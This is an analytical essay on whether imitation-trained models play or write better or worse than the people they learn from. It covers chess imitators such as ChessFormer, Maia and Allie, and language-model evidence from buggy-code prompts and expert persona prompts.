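The gains don't simply add up over a game. The network made about 38 moves per game, and 38 gains of 2.15 points would total 82 percentage points, more than its whole expected score against this opponent. Stockfish's estimates assume both sides play well afterwards, but a weak player can easily lose an advantage a few moves later.

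Even near a temperature of 0, ChessFormer 1000 chose the engine's top move less than a third of the time. This figure understates the quality of its play, because several moves are often about equally good, but it is still far below the theoretical cases in which the vote is always right. The vote made the network play like a median Lichess player, presumably with most of that player's weaknesses.

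### The likeliest character is not the likeliest move

ChessFormer writes its moves one character at a time, and the temperature applies to each character separately rather than to the whole move. This changes how often each move comes up at temperatures below 1, but not at 1.

Suppose the demonstrators' choices in some position are as follows.

| Move | Share of demonstrators |
| --- | --- |
| e4 | 35% |
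| Nf3 | 25% |
| Nc3 | 20% |
| d4 | 20% |

The demonstrators' most common move is e4, but ChessFormer chooses its move one character at a time. For the first character, N (for knight) has a probability of 25% + 20% = 45%, against 35% for e and 20% for d, so ChessFormer chooses N. The next character is then f with a probability of 56% or c with 44%. The network therefore plays Nf3, which only a quarter of the demonstrators chose.

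The effect begins well above temperature 0. At 0.5, a vote-like sharpening of whole moves would give e4 a probability of 46%, while sharpening each character separately gives e4 and Nf3 about 34% each. Character-by-character sharpening tends to favour pieces that have several plausible moves, because the probabilities of those moves are added together at the first character.

The theory treats each output as a single choice, so its "majority vote" isn't quite what ChessFormer did. Lower temperatures still made the networks stronger, but a true majority vote could have produced a larger or smaller gain than Zhang and colleagues measured. They could find out by calculating the probability of every legal move, usually a few dozen, and always playing the most probable one.

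### The Maia bots on Lichess

The Maia networks give each move its own probability, so they don't have this problem. According to their documentation, copied on Ecosyste.ms, the networks play the same move every time. The Lichess bots are therefore close to a pure vote, apart from an opening book that adds some variety. Anderson and colleagues compare playing Maia 1100 to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, because the players' individual mistakes tend to average out.

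Three of the networks have Lichess accounts, and their ratings there come largely from games against people. The bot maia1 learned from players rated 1100 to 1199. At one time its ratings were 1520 in bullet, which is faster than blitz, 1530 in rapid, and 1576 in classical, the slowest category. At another time they were 1432 in blitz, 1513 in rapid and 1582 in classical. The bot maia5 learned from players rated 1500 to 1599, and its ratings were 1686 in bullet, 1498 in blitz and 1662 in rapid. The bot maia9 learned from players rated 1900 to 1999, and its rapid ratings were between 1751 and 1761.

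Rapid is the one speed for which there are figures for all three bots:

| Bot | Ratings of its demonstrators | Its own rapid rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| maia1 | 1100–1199 | 1513–1530 |
| maia5 | 1500–1599 | 1662 |
| maia9 | 1900–1999 | 1751–1761 |

The demonstrators' ratings rise by 800 points from maia1 to maia9, but the bots' ratings rise by only about 235. Maia1, which learned from the weakest players, is rated more than 300 points above them, while maia9, which learned from the strongest, is rated about 140 points below the bottom of their range.

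Other sources agree that maia1 is much stronger than its demonstrators. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives its blitz rating as 1487, and *ChessArena* (2025) puts it at about 1600. Zhang and colleagues say that maia1's consistent play at about 1500 was the main inspiration for the ChessFormer experiments.

The vote explains maia1's result well, since weak players make many mistakes and a good share of these are probably spread across different moves, but it explains maia9's less easily. A real vote among 1900-rated players could be worse than its members only if they shared many of their errors. More likely, maia9 fails to predict what such a vote would choose, partly because strong players calculate ahead and the network does not.

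### How reliable are the ratings?

The Maia bots also matter because ChessFormer's ratings depend on them. The bots' ratings are based on people's results, Stockfish's on the bots' results, and ChessFormer's on Stockfish's results, so any error in an early step carries through to ChessFormer's ratings.

The stated margins of about 50 points cover only chance variation from playing a limited number of games. At one point maia1 had a blitz rating of 1432 and a classical rating of 1582. The network doesn't use the clock, so the 150-point gap must come mostly from the opponents and from differences between the rating pools. Zhang and colleagues don't report the speed of their calibration games, and that choice could easily have moved all of ChessFormer's ratings by 100 points or more.

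Their networks also faced only Stockfish, whose lower levels mix strong moves with deliberate mistakes. A player who scores well against such an opponent might not score as well against people of the same rating. People who play a bot regularly can also learn its habits, which may have lowered the Maia bots' ratings.

The demonstrators' ratings are also uncertain. The cap of 1000 applies to ratings rather than skill, so the training games must include some quickly improving players who were already better than their ratings.

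These problems can't plausibly explain ChessFormer 1000's gain of 450 to 500 points. They matter more for ChessFormer 1300, whose lead over its cap is only about 200 points. They also make it impossible to tell whether ChessFormer 1500 exceeded its demonstrators by 50 points or not at all.

#### People play against the clock

Human ratings reflect hurried moves and games lost on time, whereas ChessFormer never runs short of time. Zhang and colleagues drew their training data from nearly all the games Lichess published over ten months, so it must include many very fast games.

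The lack of time pressure alone probably doesn't explain why the networks beat their demonstrators. ChessFormer 1000 had no time pressure at a temperature of 1 either, and it did not exceed its cap there.

Some of the 500 points may reflect how much better the same people would play with time to think. Mistakes made in haste are probably more scattered than mistakes made from ignorance, and choosing the likeliest move removes scattered mistakes. ChessFormer 1000 clearly plays better than its demonstrators did in their recorded games, but this doesn't establish that it has learned more chess than the best of them. A fair test would be to give players rated 1000 unlimited time for each move and compare their choices with the network's.

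### Is a lack of diversity to blame?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure of ChessFormer 1500 to a lack of diversity in its data. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that random mistakes don't explain the difference between 1500 and 2000 players. If so, pooling would remove much of what separates 1000 from 1500 but little of what separates 1500 from 2000.

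As evidence, they measured how much players disagree, using the entropy of the moves in a position:

normalized entropy = −Σ f(m) × log₂ f(m) / log₂(number of legal moves).

The measure is 0 if everybody plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally popular. They took a million games from each dataset and averaged the measure over roughly 3,000 positions with more than 100 recorded moves. It was highest for players rated below 1000, lower for those below 1300 and lowest for those below 1500, as their explanation predicts.

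But entropy can't distinguish scattered errors from a trap. In the earlier position with scattered errors, 40% of players choose the best move and 20% choose each of three errors. If we swap the best move with one of the errors, 40% of players make the same mistake and only 20% find the best move. The entropy is the same, but the vote now picks a mistake. To test the explanation, researchers would need to count how often the most popular move is also a good one.

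Most positions after about move 16 occur only once, so the measurement also leaves out nearly all of the middlegame, where much of the serious blundering probably happens. The three datasets overlap. Every game in the 1000 dataset also meets the cap of 1500, so the pool of games for ChessFormer 1500 covered a wider range of players than the pool for ChessFormer 1000. Entropy still fell, because the stronger players in the larger pool agree with one another more often.

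Diversity did matter in a simulation where Zhang and colleagues controlled it directly. Five artificial experts sorted data into ten classes, each using the correct rule with random noise added, and a simple model learned from 10,000 of their answers. The model beat the best expert when the temperature was low and the experts' rules differed a lot. This confirms the mathematics, but the experts' errors were independent by design. For chess, they compared only three rating caps, and diversity and skill changed together. They did not train networks on more and less varied groups of players at the same rating.

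A limit on the network would explain the results equally well. All three ChessFormers ended up near 1500, whatever the rating of their demonstrators. Chess-GPT, which has the same size and nearly the same training method, also plays at roughly that level, although it learned from stronger players. Perhaps a network with 50 million parameters that must track the pieces from text cannot play much better than this after this much training. Choosing the likeliest move would then raise ChessFormer 1000 and 1300 to the limit, but it could not raise ChessFormer 1500 much above its demonstrators.

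The Maia bots provide a little evidence for this alternative. All of maia5's demonstrators come from a 100-point band around 1500, yet its rating is above that band in rapid and bullet games. So a vote among players at this level can apparently help. The evidence is weak because maia5's blitz rating is slightly below the band, and because its ratings differ between speeds by as much as its lead over the band.

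Training a larger network on the same games below 1500 could distinguish the two explanations. It should stay at about 1500 if diversity is the problem, but exceed its demonstrators if the smaller network's capacity is the problem. Zhang and colleagues trained only one size, and nobody appears to have independently replicated their chess experiments.

### Strength without a model of the player

In the proofs, the imitator has only the pooled move frequencies and no estimate of any player's skill. It can still beat the best demonstrator, just as the average policy, sampled at a temperature near 0, outscored the strong players in the earlier example with two kinds of player.

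ChessFormer's strength is therefore not evidence that it models skill, because the average policy alone would be enough to produce it. It isn't evidence against skill inference either, since ChessFormer, like Chess-GPT, receives the whole record of the game and could use it to estimate how good the players are.

Zhang and colleagues plotted the network's activations as a map on which similar game positions lie close together. Their blog post describes the map as showing the colour of the player, so the network evidently separates White from Black. The paper says that the map captures "the identity of the black and white player", which could be misread as meaning that the network distinguishes individual players.

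Another commenter on the LessWrong post about Zhang and colleagues' paper called "transcendence" an overhyped name for "a simple ensemble effect". The commenter compared it to Francis Galton's finding that a crowd's pooled guesses of an animal's weight were very accurate, and added that the benefit disappears at the high end. ChessFormer did stop exceeding its demonstrators at a rating of 1500, but that is only about the median on Lichess. The disagreement is mostly about the name, since Zhang and colleagues themselves write that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. They do report that low temperatures also improved language models' answers to questions about short texts.

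Zhang and colleagues also mention Decision Transformer, a method that relies on something closer to a representation of skill. It learns from records of behaviour labelled with how well each attempt turned out. Users can then request a better result than any in the data, and the model sometimes achieves it. To do this, it has to connect good results with the behaviour that produces them, which a vote among demonstrators doesn't require.

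Researchers could still get evidence about skill inference from playing strength if they chose the right positions. Suppose half the players are strong and half are weak, and they respond to the earlier trap as follows.

| Move | Strong players | Weak players | Pooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best move | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| Trap | 20% | 70% | 45% |
| Other | 20% | 20% | 20% |

At a temperature near 0, an imitator that knows only the average policy falls into the trap every time. An imitator that infers skill plays the best move when it thinks the player is more than 60% likely to be strong. It would therefore avoid the trap after a well-played game, but not after a badly played one that reached the same position.

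Suitable positions include the one with the tempting ...b6 and the transitional positions that Tang and colleagues found with Maia-2. Zhang and colleagues did not compare games in this way. Their results show how much an imitator can gain from the vote, but not whether ChessFormer takes the same vote in every game or gives more weight to players who resemble the one it is imitating.

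## Whether an imitator plays as well as the rating it is given

Predicting the moves of players rated 2400 is different from playing as well as they do. Move-matching accuracy weights every move equally, but one bad move can lose a chess game.

Suppose a 2400 player makes a losing blunder once every 200 moves, and an imitator does so once every 40. Whoever blunders first loses, and the game is a draw if neither has blundered after 40 moves each. The imitator's blunders make up only 2.5% of its moves, so they can't lower its accuracy by more than 2.5 percentage points. But it scores only about 26% against the real player, which is a gap of nearly 180 points by the Elo formula.

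The training loss also doesn't depend on how bad a mistake is. When the model gives probability to a move the player didn't make, the penalty is the same whether that move is good or loses the queen.

Strong players also calculate, and a master may spend a minute following one line of play in a difficult position. A network without search does the same amount of computation for every move, so it may recognise the kind of sacrifice a 2400 player would consider but be unable to determine whether it works in this position.

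### An imitator that thinks longer when people do

The most direct evidence comes from Allie, an imitator introduced in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2025). Allie processes a game as a list of moves, much as a language model processes words. Its network has 355 million parameters and started from the weights of GPT-2, an early language model. It then trained on 91 million Lichess blitz games from 2022, with roughly equal numbers from each 100-point rating band.

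Two vectors at the start of the list represent the players' ratings. Each is a blend of a weak vector and a strong vector, which in Allie stand for ratings of 500 and 3000. Maia-3 later adopted this scheme with different endpoints.

At every turn, Allie predicts the next move (which can be a resignation), how many seconds a person would think about it, and who will win. It learned to predict all three from human games, without help from an engine. Its predicted thinking times correlate at 0.70 with the real ones. Its forecasts of the winner are about as good as those based on Stockfish's evaluations, and better when the players' ratings differ by more than 100 points. In the middlegames of such games, Allie picks the winner 79% of the time and Stockfish 70%, partly because only Allie receives the ratings.

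Allie can also search. It explores possible continuations, estimates who would win after each, and uses the estimates to revise its move probabilities. The number of continuations is proportional to the predicted thinking time and averages 50 per move, so a position that would make people think three times as long as usual gets about 150. The search approximately finds the probabilities π that maximise

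Σ Q(m) × π(m) − λ × D(π, p),

where Q(m) is the estimated result after move m, p is the network's original prediction, and D measures how far π departs from p. The constant λ sets the price of departing from human play. A move that people rarely choose must therefore look much better than the alternatives before Allie is likely to play it.

### How strong Allie was against people

Four versions of Allie played blitz on Lichess, along with a system that always used the original Maia network closest to the opponent's rating. Together they played 7,483 games against 2,412 people. Three versions of Allie received the opponent's rating as their own, so they would score 50% against everyone if they played at the rating they were given. The fourth always received a rating of 2500 and always played the most likely move.

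The developers grouped the opponents into 200-point rating ranges and estimated each system's rating from its results against each group. The error is the difference between that estimate and the group's average rating.

| System | Continuations searched per move | Mean error | Largest error | Rating against 1100-rated players | Rating against 2500-rated players |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
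| Nearest original Maia | None | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, sampling at temperature 1 | None | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, set to 2500, likeliest move | None | 328 | 677 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie, fixed search | 50 | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, adaptive search | 50 on average | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

Without search, the sampling version played at about the right level against weak opponents but was about 350 rating points too weak against the strongest. Adaptive search added 392 points against the strongest group but only 62 against the weakest. Despite the large gain against strong opponents, move-matching accuracy over all ratings rose only from 55.7% to 55.9%, with the improvement coming at ratings of 2300 and above.

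Search may have added so little at the lowest ratings because Allie's forecasts of the winner also take the ratings into account. Losing a knight changes the likely result less between two beginners than between two masters, so the search is less likely to overrule the predicted move. The developers did not test this explanation.

If the games were spread evenly over the systems and groups, each estimate would be based on about 190 games and have a margin of error of nearly 50 points. A gain of 392 points is too large to be due to chance, but the difference between 2528 and 2500 could be.

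A bigger problem is that a system's estimated rating depends on its opponents. With the same settings, the version set to 2500 performed at 1799 against the weakest group and at 2260 against the strongest. It won nearly every game against the weakest group, and at a score of 98%, a change of one percentage point shifts the estimate by about 70 rating points. Maia 1900 shows a similar discrepancy. Its Lichess rapid rating is about 1750, so it should score under 2% against players rated above 2400, but the nearest-Maia system scored 12.5% against them.

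Blitz and rapid are separate rating pools, and strong players may also be careless against a bot, which would improve its results. Berg found that players do better against much stronger opponents than the formula predicts. If that holds here, the version of Allie without search was more than 350 points weaker than its strongest opponents.

### Is the missing search to blame?

Sampling explains part of the shortfall. Playing the most likely move instead raised Allie's performance against the strongest group from 2136 to 2260, which still left it more than 200 points short. The developers conclude that neither a rating input nor a lower temperature may be enough to match strong players.

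Both kinds of search examined 50 continuations per move on average, but the adaptive version performed 210 points better against the strongest group. The gain came from concentrating the search on positions where people stop to think. This is what one would expect if strong players owe much of their advantage to calculation at critical moments.

With the same setting of 50 continuations, Allie came within 95 points of every group of opponents from 1100 to 2500, which is unlikely to be luck. Matching only one group would prove little, because search makes almost any chess program stronger and the number 50 is arbitrary. With 500 continuations, Allie would presumably have played too well.

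#### Strong play without search

Strong play doesn't strictly require search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 270 million parameters on positions from 10 million Lichess games. They used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, and trained the network to predict these 15.3 billion estimates. To play, the network picks the legal move with the highest predicted chance of winning, without examining any replies. It reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against people.

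Against other bots its rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons, including differences between the two pools of players. Chess masters who reviewed the games found that most losses to bots resulted from a single tactical blunder that the opponent exploited, much as in the calculation with the 2400 player.

This network had a better teacher than Allie, and it learned how good each possible move was rather than which moves people played. To measure how much the second difference matters, Ruoss and colleagues trained smaller networks either to predict Stockfish's estimates or to copy the move it judged best. The ratings are relative to the network that copied moves.

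| What the network learned to predict | Trained on the same games | Trained on the same number of examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The value of each move | +492 | +252 |
| The value of each position | +257 | +264 |
| Stockfish's best move | 0 | 0 |

A game provides far more examples of move values than of best moves, since a typical position has about 30 legal moves. Even with equal numbers of examples, learning move values gave a rating about 250 points higher than learning best moves. Ruoss and colleagues think the main reason is that a record of the best move leaves out how good the alternatives were. They suspect that copying Stockfish's full distribution over moves would remove most of the difference.

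The copied moves in this experiment were Stockfish's, so it doesn't measure how much imitating people weakens play. But human game records omit the same information and also contain many bad moves. Allie's weakness against strong players could therefore come from lacking information about how much a mistake lowers its chance of winning, as well as from not looking ahead. Its search supplies both kinds of information, because it follows possible continuations and uses Allie's forecasts of the winner.

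Results for two engine networks in the same study suggest that both matter. AlphaZero's network had a tournament rating of 1777 when it played its first choice, 1992 when it compared the estimated values of the positions one move ahead, and 2470 with a search of 400 continuations. For Leela, the figures were 2292, 2418 and 2858. Comparing values one move ahead provided between a fifth and a third of the total gain, and deeper search provided the rest. The split could differ for a network trained on human moves, which researchers could test by having Allie compare its forecasts after each legal move and search no further.

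#### Looking ahead inside the network

A network without search may still look ahead somewhat within a single pass. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined Leela's move-proposing network on puzzles with known best continuations. Linear probes could partly recover where pieces would move up to seven moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, though accuracy for the seventh was low.

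To test whether the network uses this information, Cruz replaced its activations for one square with those from a slightly altered position. When the square was the destination of a later move in the solution, the network often became less likely to find the right first move. The size of the effect varied greatly with the type of position. In puzzles with two good continuations, disrupting the squares involved in one often made the network choose the other.

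So a single pass can take some future moves into account, but Leela's network is a favourable case because it learned to reproduce the results of Leela's own searches and could already solve most of the puzzles. Cruz's experiments don't show whether an imitator of human players also learns to look ahead.

Allie's forecasts have at least one limit. In one of its developers' examples, White could win by sacrificing the queen, and the human player found the move, but Allie gave Black a 67% chance of winning.

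Psychologists have questioned how much strong players depend on calculation. *Matilda* (2026), which describes a system that uses an engine to re-rank Maia-3's suggested moves, cites Adriaan de Groot's finding that masters calculate little more than weaker players do. Later work by Chase and Simon attributed masters' advantage to noticing the right moves. If so, a better network could make up much of the difference without search. But a little extra calculation could still account for many of the masters' wins if it catches the rare losing blunder.

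### Ratings above those in the data

The problem gets worse when a user requests a rating higher than any demonstrator's. Maia-2 can't represent such a rating separately, because Tang and colleagues gave it one category for everyone above 2000. A request for 2800 therefore has the same effect as one for 2050.

A blended input has no such limit. Allie's scale ends at 3000, but a request for 3500 gives 1.2 times the strong vector minus 0.2 times the weak one. Maia-3's scale runs to 5000, and a request for 4000 gives a blend of 20% weak and 80% strong. No human is rated anywhere near 5000, which *Chessformer* describes as "engine-level". The strong vector's value comes entirely from games between players rated far below that, and nothing in training determines how the later layers should respond to it.

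The closest chess evidence comes from the other end of the rating scale, where UniMaia drifted back towards stronger play. If Siu and Istead are right that the Leela network inside UniMaia caused the drift, an imitator trained from scratch may not drift this way.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy video game StarCraft II, is another possible source of evidence. In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) trained an updated version of its network to imitate players rated above 3500, on a scale that runs to about 7000, and gave it each player's rating as an input. To get the network's best play, they set this input "to the highest value". That presumably means the top of the existing range, so it doesn't test ratings above that range.

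Their results also suggest that the network could learn more from the best players than it did with the rating input alone. The imitator won 84% of its games against one of the game's built-in opponents, and 89% after further training on games won by players rated above 6200. When trained only on players above 6000, it won 65%, probably because there were so few of their games. Mathieu and colleagues trained one network per setting, so the five-point gain is less certain than the 19-point drop.

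Networks were also trained with the result of each game as an input, so that a win could be requested later. These networks did no better than ordinary imitation, even though the training data contained plenty of wins.

There appears to be no good test of how an imitator plays when it is given a rating above any in its training data. Such a test would be easy to run in chess. Researchers could take an imitator that uses a blended rating input, train it only on players rated below 1800, set it to 2200, and compare its moves with those of real 2200 players. They would also need to measure its strength at both 1800 and 2200 with the same temperature. Otherwise, they might credit the higher rating for an improvement that came from always choosing the most likely move.

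### Too strong at the bottom, too weak at the top

The results so far suggest that imitators tend to play better than the weak players they imitate and worse than the strong ones. The ChessFormer networks and the Maia bots fit this pattern, and two other projects support the finding about strong players.

Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, trained a network with 210 million parameters on about a billion games between players rated at least 1800. The network always plays the legal move it predicts is most likely, and its rating is 1837. Further training on games by players rated at least 2200, a minimum 400 points higher, raised its rating by only about 50 points, to 1890. Badanin measured both ratings against a weakened Stockfish, on a scale that isn't equivalent to Lichess ratings, so the figures don't prove that either network is weaker than the players it learned from.

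The original AlphaStar first learned from 971,000 recordings of players rated above 3500, the top 22%, according to *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021). *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that the version trained only by imitation reached an average rating of 3699 on the same scale, above 84% of players. The 16% of players above it make up nearly three-quarters of the top 22%, so it ranked below most players good enough to be demonstrators. After training by playing against versions of itself, AlphaStar reached about 6050.

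The first half of the pattern depends on how the imitator chooses its moves. At a temperature of 1, Allie played at 1134 against opponents rated about 1100, which is a close match. The ChessFormer networks outplayed their demonstrators only at low temperatures, and the Maia bots always play the most likely move. Imitators can therefore play as badly as weak players if they sample their moves.

Weak play is also easier to match than strong play because the network can usually play better than a low rating requires, but a high rating can't make it find a move that it is unable to work out. When Jiao and colleagues retrained only Maia-2's output layer, its share of best moves at the lowest ratings rose from 14% to 83% in the positions they had selected. Maia-2 therefore uses less of what it has computed when it is given a low rating.

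Allie still fell short against strong players when it played the most likely move, and only search removed the shortfall. The rating at which the shortfall begins differs between imitators. Allie without search kept up with opponents rated up to about 2100, while ChessFormer 1500 played little or no better than the players it learned from, who were much weaker than 2100.

Larger or better-designed networks might raise this limit. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, increasing the network from 9 million to 270 million parameters added 274 rating points without search. Maia-3 also predicts human moves more accurately than Allie does with search, and its lead grows with the players' ratings. But Allie gained almost 400 rating points from a change that hardly affected its prediction accuracy, so we can't tell from Maia-3's better predictions how well it would play if set to 2500.

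## Whether a text model tracks the competence of the author

Language models learn to predict text much as chess imitators learn to predict moves, which suggests an argument from games to text:

1. The people who wrote the training text differ in competence.
2. What an author has written so far reveals some of that competence.
3. Using this evidence improves a model's predictions, so training rewards it.
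4. The competence that a model infers then governs what it writes.

If all of this is true, a prompt that looks unskilled will draw out unskilled work, even from a model that could do better.

The argument applies most directly to base models, which have learned only to predict text. Developers train most models further, for example by rewarding answers that people find helpful. These models do more than imitate, and they may have learned to answer well even when the user writes badly. Most of the recent evidence comes from these models, so it tests the argument only indirectly.

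### Chess played by general language models

General language models are trained on text that includes records of chess games, so chess can test the argument in a field where skill is measured with ratings. In September 2023, OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model trained to follow instructions that continues a text instead of holding a conversation. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, had it play on Lichess by continuing game records. Each record began with a header naming the players as Garry Kasparov, rated 2900, and Magnus Carlsen, rated 2800.

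The header has the same role as the rating input in Maia-2. Carlini thought it made little difference but did not test this. It did not produce play at 2900. An update to the online post *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* puts the model's rating at about 1800 to 2000, and one commenter there found it much weaker after an unusual opening.

The training data may limit how much a header can affect the model's moves. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, quotes an OpenAI paper which reports that the chess games in GPT-4's training data were all by players rated 1800 or higher. If OpenAI filtered the data for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct in the same way, that model was trained on few games by weak players and had little chance to learn how people rated 1000 play.

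The moves themselves clearly affected the model's play. When White brought out the king on move two, a joke opening called the Bongcloud, the model answered with the same terrible move. Carlini guesses that people who play the Bongcloud are usually joking and that their opponents often join in, as Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura once did. The reply is therefore a good prediction for a joke game, but it doesn't show that the model was imitating beginners. Another commenter on the ChatGPT post kept moving the white king forward, and the model copied each step and was checkmated on move nine.

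Carlini also ran a version of the test proposed earlier, in which two games reach the same position by different routes. A program found absurd but legal sequences of moves leading to the positions in a set of Lichess puzzles. In one, a player leaves the queen where a pawn can take it. On the same puzzles, the model did only about half as well after these sequences as after the real games. An imitator given only the board position would have done equally well after either.

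Carlini gives two explanations. The model may have inferred that the players were weak and predicted weaker moves, or the strange sequence may have disrupted its record of where the pieces stood. Either explanation could also account for Chess-GPT's collapse after random opening moves. A useful control would be a sequence that is odd without being bad, such as one in which both players repeatedly move their knights out and back. If the model solved puzzles normally after that, a disrupted record of the board would be a less likely explanation.

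#### Completion and chat

Without a helpful prompt, chat models play chess much worse than completion models. According to *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT-3.5 could no longer produce a legal move by move 8 of one ordinary conversational game and by move 14 of another. When the prompt described it as a grandmaster and included the full game record at every turn, it played legally for 20 to 30 moves, at roughly the level of a 1000-rated player.

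The post attributes this to the full record, because it looks like the game records in the training data, though one could also read it as the word "grandmaster" drawing out a stronger player. Later experiments by a blogger called Dynomight support the post's explanation. Willison reports that Dynomight brought the chat model GPT-4o almost to the level of GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. The two most effective changes, neither of which described the player as strong, were to include three examples of positions with legal replies and to have the model repeat all the earlier moves before adding its own.

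The gap between completion and chat therefore shows that a model can have an ability that some prompts don't bring out, but it gives no particular reason to think that the model was imitating a weak player.

### How text differs from a game record

Authors differ in competence, but they have no single rating. An excellent doctor may write terrible code. Even within one subject, a useful description of an author's competence may need many numbers. *KASER* (Duan, Fernandez and Lan, 2026) introduces a system that predicts the code students will write, including their mistakes. For a course with 50 exercises, the system tracks each student's mastery of 50 separate skills. A text model that inferred only an author's general level of competence would often mispredict the next paragraph.

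A chess record contains every blunder, but authors and editors remove many mistakes from a text before publication. Developers then filter the training data, as OpenAI did with its chess games. A model may therefore see relatively few examples of how an incompetent author continues a text.

Text also differs from chess in that the author can change in the middle of a document. On a programming forum, a question with broken code is often followed by an answer from someone who can fix it. A good predictor should recognise the beginner in the question and still predict an expert's reply. Bad text is evidence of more bad text only while the same person, or someone of similar ability, is writing. This is less of a problem in chess because sites usually pair players of similar strength.

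Inferring competence may also help a model less in text than in chess. Suppose that half of all programmers put a bug in 5% of the functions they write, and the other half in 30%. Knowing which kind of programmer is writing reduces the loss from predicting whether a function contains a bug by about 0.09 bits per function. If the loss from predicting all of a function's text is 100 bits, that is a reduction of less than a thousandth. In the earlier chess example with two kinds of player, knowing the player's type removed about a sixth of the loss.

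This probably understates the benefit of tracking competence, because careless programmers also choose different names, comments and layouts. A model that infers what kind of programmer wrote the code can predict all of these better. But it could then learn to imitate a beginner's style more thoroughly than a beginner's mistakes.

Even so, the effect on what an ideal imitator writes could be large. In the same example, with no information about the programmer, it would put a bug in 17.5% of functions. That figure would fall to 12% after three correct functions by the same person, or rise to 30% after three buggy ones.

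### Buggy examples and buggy code

OpenAI ran almost this experiment when it introduced Codex, a GPT model further trained on public code from GitHub, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021). Codex is now obsolete as a programming tool, but it is a useful test case because its further training also consisted of predicting human work.

The experiment used 158 short programming problems, each with a written description and tests. For 30 of the problems, the researchers wrote solutions with a subtle bug. Before each test problem, Codex saw three other problems with solutions that were either all correct or all buggy. One buggy solution was meant to list the planets between two given planets, but it worked only if the planet closer to the Sun was given first.

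Codex wrote correct code less often after the buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Telling it to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped only a little. Codex also did worse with no examples than with correct ones. An ideal imitator would show the same order, although correct examples may help for other reasons, such as showing the model what a solution should look like.

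#### What the widening gap means

*Inverse Scaling* (2023) classifies this result as unwanted imitation, because buggy code in the training data probably precedes more buggy code. It also notes that larger models wrote correct code more often than smaller ones in both conditions, so even with buggy examples they did not do worse in absolute terms.

The widening gap is weaker evidence than it may seem. Suppose buggy examples always reduce a model's correct answers by a fifth. A model that normally solves 10% of the problems loses two percentage points, while one that solves 50% loses ten. The gap grows even though the bugs have the same proportional effect on both models.

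Chen and colleagues considered whether buggy examples simply confuse Codex because they are unlike its training data. They thought this was unlikely to be a large factor, since GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they had chosen common kinds of bug, such as counting one step too many. They did not rule out that Codex copied the particular mistakes in its prompt, which would require no estimate of the programmer's competence.

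A model that copies should mostly repeat the kinds of bug it has just seen, while one that infers that the programmer is careless should also make unrelated mistakes. If clumsy code and bugs go together in the training data, the model that infers should write buggier code even after examples that are correct but clumsy.

#### Later work on bugs

The closest later studies address different questions. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) put the potential bug inside the function the model had to finish. Across four models, the share of solutions that passed the tests fell from 41.1–54.9% to 0.5–3.1%.

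This huge drop is poor evidence that the models recognised an unskilled author. In some cases they wrote the same continuation as before, apparently ignoring the bug, which is the opposite of drawing conclusions about the author from it. In others they may have recognised the problem but could not work around it.

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, tested seven models on 546 bugs that human programmers had made in well-known Java projects. They gave each model the code before the faulty line and had it write the next line. GPT-4 got 12.27% of these lines right, compared with 29.85% of ordinary lines. On average, 44.44% of the models' bugs were identical to the original human bug, and for GPT-4o, 82.61% were.

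The code in this experiment's prompts comes from established projects, so it does not look unskilled. The models may have memorised the old faulty versions, or programmers of all levels may tend to get these lines wrong. In either case, the average policy is enough to explain the errors.

*Model See, Model Do?* (2026) found that code models tended to generate the buggy version of a line even when the corrected version was more common in their training data. One measure of the models' internal probabilities favoured the corrected versions. These models may therefore have more information about correct code than their output suggests, but that difference need not come from inferring who is writing.

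*StudentEval* (2023) collected prompts written by beginning programmers and found that many were unreliable, with the same prompt sometimes producing working code and sometimes not. This doesn't establish that the model tracks the author's competence, because beginners may leave out information the model needs, and the collection has no prompts by experienced programmers for comparison. To test this, researchers would need to rewrite each prompt in an expert's style without adding information, then see whether the code improved.

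### Telling the model that it is an expert

Users can also state the author's competence by opening a prompt with, for example, "You are an expert in biology". This resembles giving Maia-2 a high rating. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) notes that research on whether such prompts help remains mixed.

Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, tested nine open models fine-tuned to follow instructions on 27 tasks, comprising 21,575 questions about facts, reasoning and mathematics. Expert personas improved accuracy or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the wording.

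The team also tried six levels of education, from "uneducated" to graduate. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.7 percentage points per level, which would be about 3.5 points from the lowest level to the highest. Real people at these levels would differ far more on questions about chemistry or engineering. The models seem to have reproduced the order of the levels, but not nearly the size of the differences between them.

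Details unrelated to competence sometimes mattered more. Giving the model a name or a favourite colour lowered accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst case. That figure overstates the typical effect because it is the worst result from several names or colours, but a separate analysis also found a significant average drop. A change in performance after a persona prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model has responded to the stated competence.

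*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested six models and found that expert personas can make answers less accurate. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, overall accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. In one case, a model correctly calculated that two dice have a 35 in 36 chance of totalling at least 3, but got the same question wrong when the prompt gave it the persona of a mathematics expert.

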